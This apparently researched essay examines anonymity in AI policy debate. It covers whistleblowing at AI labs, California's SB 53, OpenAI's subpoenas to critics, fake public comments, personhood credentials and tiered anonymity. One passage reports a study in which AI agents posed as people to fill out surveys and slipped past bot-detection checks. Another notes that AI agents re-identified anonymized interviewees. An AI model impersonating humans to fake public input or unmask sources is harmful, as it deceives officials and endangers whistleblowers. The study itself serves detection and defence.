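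A similar gap exists for data that government agencies buy. It led to a public dispute in February 2026 between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic supplied Claude to the department but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on February 26, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But he pointed out that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that each record may be harmless, but that AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up.

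The department said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal, and that it must be free to use AI for any lawful purpose. Amodei was worried about surveillance that is currently legal, so both sides could oppose illegal surveillance and still disagree. The department reasonably argued that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide what the military may do. That argument is stronger where legislators have considered the question, but Congress has not passed a law on combining purchased data with AI.

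After Anthropic refused to give way, the department labeled it a risk to the military's supply chain, and the company sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. Because Anthropic is a party to the dispute, its statement is better evidence of its own position than of what the department planned to do. Its refusal applies only to its own models. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within days, saying that its terms also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. An agency that disliked both companies' terms could still use a downloadable model that no supplier controls.

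## Public deliberation about AI

Congress has not decided whether agencies may use AI to combine records they buy, and it will decide better if it hears from people who have seen such systems in use. Other decisions about AI also depend on people who could lose something by speaking. Lawmakers writing safety rules need engineers to tell them what unreleased models can do, and hospital regulators need nurses to tell them where AI software fails. A company that asks the public how its chatbot should behave learns little if people give the answers they think are expected.

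### Warnings from inside AI companies

Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but usually only employees know about models still in development. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside the companies. Whistleblower laws didn't help much, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

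Six of the 13 signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign openly. Former employees had less to lose, but they took risks too. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed by name, had put nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

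The letter asked companies for a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. But signers who gave their names could do more to press their warning. In September 2024 one of them, Saunders, testified to a Senate committee that he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions on its own (Saunders 2024). Senators could question him, which they couldn't do with an unnamed signer.

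Many more employees signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, and its more than 1,200 signers included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A July 28 copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signers, 267 of them (24 percent) anonymous.

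This statement was unusually safe to sign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even so, almost a quarter of the signers signed anonymously. The list doesn't include their reasons, which might include worries about a future employer, a visa application or harassment by strangers.

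In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources who said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may hold back even when that is costly.

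Readers can't tell how many of these sources work on safety or how many held each view. But a reporter who knows the sources' identities can check whether they are in a position to know what they claim, which nobody can do for a wholly anonymous post. AI attribution could undermine this arrangement, because an AI company has years of signed messages from each employee to compare with a source's quoted words, and it knows who had access to each test result. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often a company could identify a source this way.

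Some insiders criticize their employers openly and get results. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the researchers had criticized. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, two current employees, including its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly confirmed parts of it (Fortune, 2026).

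This is good evidence that AI insiders are not generally silent. But top researchers are extremely scarce, and some have been offered packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so their employers are very reluctant to lose them. Junior engineers and contractors don't have that protection.

OpenAI also fired three employees at the start of October. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Even if OpenAI's account is correct, colleagues who can't tell which side is right have a reason to be more careful.

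### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, gives employees of AI companies some whistleblower protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a violation of the law to the authorities, including a company's false statement about its safety practices. Employees responsible for managing safety risks may also report a danger that breaks no law, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer would have trouble showing that a new kind of failure meets that threshold.

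The law doesn't cover contractors, although companies often hire them to look for dangerous behavior in models. According to a California Assembly analysis, removing contractors was one of the ways the bill was narrowed. The law also doesn't protect people who go to the press, so it would not have helped Mills's sources.

Large AI companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send the reporter monthly updates and tell the board about the reports every quarter. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but LawAI points out that she can claim protection from retaliation only if she also had "reasonable cause" for her belief. If she didn't, only her anonymity protects her. AI attribution could remove that anonymity, though the company may not need AI to identify her. If she describes a test that only four people saw, the company can already narrow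 its search to those four.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and $10,000 is 0.002 percent of that amount. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

The United States has no general federal law for private-sector whistleblowers. A Senate bill from May 2025 would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken the law. In June 2026 two senators proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defense bill, this time including contractors. Both were still proposals in August, when Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protections, wrote about them. In September ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, signed a coalition letter that cites "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason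 for the Senate to set binding safety standards.

The European Union lets people who work with AI providers report violations anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can answer officials' questions through a secure inbox without saying who they are, which removes one of the main drawbacks of an anonymous tip. EU protection against retaliation was due to cover these reports from August 2, 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, but artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may apply it late.

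### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

People who speak under their own names can face legal pressure without anyone having to identify them. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small advocacy group then campaigning for SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. NBC News found that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas. One of them, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked it to list every journalist, congressional office and former employee it had talked to about the company's restructuring.

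OpenAI's reason was a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a cofounder who now runs a rival company and was trying to block the restructuring. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this raised legitimate questions about who was funding the critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Companies in a lawsuit often subpoena outsiders, and a court might well want to know whether one side was secretly paying supposedly independent groups. Encode and the Midas Project said they had taken no money from Musk.

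The question about funding was fair, but OpenAI could have answered it without a list of everyone a group had spoken to. Such a list could expose people who had talked to the group in confidence. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticized the subpoenas and wrote that he was possibly risking his career.

The subpoenas did not silence Encode, since Calvin publicized them and SB 53 became law. Small organizations still had to spend time responding and pay legal fees, as Schauer's theory of the chilling effect would predict. Nobody knows whether former employees have become less willing to talk to such groups since then.

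### Consultations and citizen exercises

Governments often ask the public for comments before making AI policy. In early 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. Most people who respond risk nothing, but those with direct experience of a problem often work for the organization that caused it, so commenting can be risky for them.

Suppose a health ministry asks how well AI works in hospitals. The nurse who comments as "Nightshift" knows that her ward's software has twice missed signs of sepsis. She may not respond if the ministry publishes names, and even if it removes them, her manager could still recognize the two cases. AI agents have identified some of the scientists in Anthropic's anonymized interviews about AI, so she would be right to doubt a promise of anonymity.

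A vote gives fewer clues to a person's identity than a story does. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran Collective Constitutional AI. Without giving their names, about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution and trained a model to follow it.

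Some of the proposals were divisive, such as one that the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities. In Braghieri's campus experiment, students changed their answers on subjects like this when they thought classmates would see them. If participants here did the same, social pressure would affect the model's behavior as well as the discussion, because the votes determined its training.

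Voting isn't perfectly anonymous either. If organizers publish each participant's full set of votes, someone who knows how a colleague feels about a few unusual statements might identify the colleague's votes, much as researchers once matched Netflix ratings to film reviews. Publishing only the totals would avoid this, but then outside researchers couldn't check how the organizers had grouped the voters.

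### What happens when one side is quieter

Identification distorts a consultation most when it silences one side more than the other. Suppose 1,000 people have an opinion on whether hospitals should stop using an AI system, and 40 percent think they should. If half of that 40 percent stay silent because they fear their employers, and 10 percent of the others stay silent, the consultation will receive 200 responses in favor of stopping and 540 against. Support for stopping will appear to be about 27 percent.

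| Opinion | People | Silent | Respond | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals should stop using it | 400 | 200 | 200 | 27% |
| Hospitals should keep using it | 600 | 60 | 540 | 73% |

In general, if *p* is the true share who hold a view, *s* the share of them who stay silent and *t* the share of everyone else who stays silent, then:

apparent support = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*))

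With *p* at 0.4, *s* at 0.5 and *t* at 0.1, this is 0.20 / 0.74, or 27 percent.

Officials could conclude that supporters of the system outnumber critics by almost three to one, when the real ratio is three to two. If an earlier anonymous consultation had found that 40 percent supported stopping, they might also think the hospitals had won people over, although nobody had changed their mind. If the silent critics are mostly nurses who use the system, officials might think the staff have no complaints.

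The same silence can hide a majority. If 60 percent of people wanted hospitals to stop, they would write only 45 percent of the responses. At these rates of silence, any view held by fewer than about 64 percent of people would look like a minority view.

If both sides stayed silent at the same rate, each side's share of the responses would be correct however few people responded, so an official can't judge the distortion from the number of responses. The rates in this example are probably too high for most subjects. The average effect in studies of the spiral of silence would make 40 percent support look like about 35 percent.

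Nobody knows the real rates for any debate about AI policy. No experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to answer an AI consultation with or without their names, and no survey appears to have measured how many AI employees withhold a warning because they fear being identified. The organizers of an exercise like Collective Constitutional AI could run such an experiment fairly cheaply by telling a random half of the participants that their names would appear beside their votes.

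Careful officials read responses for facts and arguments instead of counting them, so the distorted shares matter less. But these officials would still not learn about the two sepsis cases if the nurse never wrote in.

### Why anonymous participation needs some checks

Officials also need to know that real people wrote the responses. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced another 8.5 million, many in the names of real people without their consent. Requiring a name would not have stopped this, because the fake comments already had names on them.

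Language models make fake comments harder to spot because each one can be worded differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to send 1,001 comments to a consultation on health coverage in Idaho. These were more than half of all the comments received, and people asked to distinguish them from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials, who removed them.

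AI agents can now complete whole surveys. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on a questionnaire about attitudes to AI, which 3,242 Americans had also answered. Each agent completed it 40 times while posing as a person of a given age and sex. Three agents ran on the researchers' own computer and cost nothing beyond electricity, and the other six cost 4 cents to $1.81 per survey. At 4 cents each, 10,000 fake responses would cost $400.

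Every agent failed at least one of the researchers' checks, but no single check reliably caught all of them. A commercial service that detects automated traffic caught none. The agents differed from real people more in their written answers than in their timing or ratings. Organizers therefore face a tradeoff, because the free text that helps them detect fake participants also makes real participants easiest to identify.

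Rilla and colleagues suggest that survey platforms verify identities and accounts more strictly. They also note that estimates of how many AI agents take surveys remain low for most platforms, so there is stronger evidence of what agents can do than of how much harm they have done. Their agents used models available by early 2026, and agents using newer models would probably be harder to detect.

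Readers also have good reason to ask who is paying a speaker. OpenAI researchers could object to Brockman's donations because they knew about them. A supposedly independent expert who is paid by an AI company or its rival should have to tell the audience. Such a rule wouldn't require publishing ordinary commenters' names or handing over a group's private messages.

Publishing under their own names also makes experts answerable for their predictions. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of AI progress up to 2026, which anyone can now compare with what happened. Writers who keep the same pseudonym can build a record too. Gwern Branwen, for example, became influential partly by arguing early that language models would keep improving as they grew. But readers can't easily check a pseudonymous writer's job, qualifications or income, which matter when the writer claims inside knowledge.

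### Proving that someone is a person

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues propose a way to keep out fake participants without learning anyone's name. The nurse could use such a credential to answer the ministry's consultation.

- An issuer, such as a passport office, checks that she is a real person and that it hasn't already given her a credential. It then puts one on her phone.
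- When she opens the consultation website, her phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential. The proof doesn't reveal which one.
- The website receives a code that is always the same for her on that site but different on every other site. It can reject a second response from her, but it can't find out her name or link her to accounts elsewhere. The issuer doesn't learn that she visited the site.

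This would make identities more durable without making them more traceable. The student who sent 7.7 million comments could have sent only one under his own credential.

People could still sell or lend their credentials. If 10,000 people each accepted $20 to let someone respond in their name, the fake responses would cost $200,000 instead of $400. That would put off many pranksters but not a large company or a foreign government. People might also get several credentials if more than one organization issued them. And a credential proves only that a person controls an account, so that person could have an AI write everything.

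Requiring a credential could exclude some people altogether. Anyone without identity papers might be unable to get one, and an issuer could refuse one to a critic of the government. Users would also have to trust that the system protects their anonymity, because people who think the state can trace them may stay silent even if it can't. Adler and colleagues recognize these risks to access and free expression, and the power that issuers would gain.

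A personhood credential also protects anonymity only at login. The nurse's manager could still recognize the two sepsis cases. These credentials therefore suit votes and multiple-choice surveys better than testimony.

### Tying verification to reach

Another proposal would leave most people anonymous and verify only those with a large audience. Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins (2025) argue in *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* that governments should require platforms to sort accounts by a score based on followers, views and shares.

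| Tier | Typical accounts | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal accounts and hobby groups | No identity check |
| 2 | Niche influencers and local news pages | The platform privately verifies legal identity |
| 3 | Celebrities and national media | Independent fact-checking before the platform promotes a post |

Accounts in the second tier would also have to disclose paid endorsements, which would help readers tell whether a company is paying someone to praise its AI. The public would still not see account holders' legal names. The platform would encrypt its identity records, log everyone who looked at them, and disclose a name only through a legal process.

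Khachaturov and colleagues cite Reddit as evidence that this can work, because its volunteer moderators set stricter rules as their forums grow. But most of those rules require an older account or a record of popular posts. They encourage users to keep the same username and seldom involve legal identity, so they support lasting pseudonyms more than the second tier. Moderators' choice of these rules also doesn't prove that the rules reduce misinformation.

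The proposal would do little about large numbers of small accounts. Someone could run 10,000 AI accounts, each with too few followers to require an identity check, and make an unpopular AI policy look popular. Khachaturov and colleagues acknowledge that users may evade the rules by moving to other services or using bots to reset their reach. Such a law would also face constitutional problems in the United States, where courts protect anonymous speech. The researchers suggest granting immunity from lawsuits over users' posts only to platforms that adopt the tiers.

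The proposal is riskiest for whistleblowers, whom Khachaturov and colleagues want to protect. A single post that spread widely enough would move an account into a higher tier. If the nurse's post about the sepsis cases reached a million people, the platform would have to ask who she was just when her hospital most wanted to know. She would have to either lose her audience or hand over her name and hope that no thief, court or government got it.

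China already requires commentary accounts with more than 500,000 followers to show their owners' real names, and some owners closed their accounts for fear of surveillance. Khachaturov and colleagues want courts and independent monitors to prevent such abuse. Those safeguards depend on the government that runs the system, and a later government could remove them while keeping the list of names.
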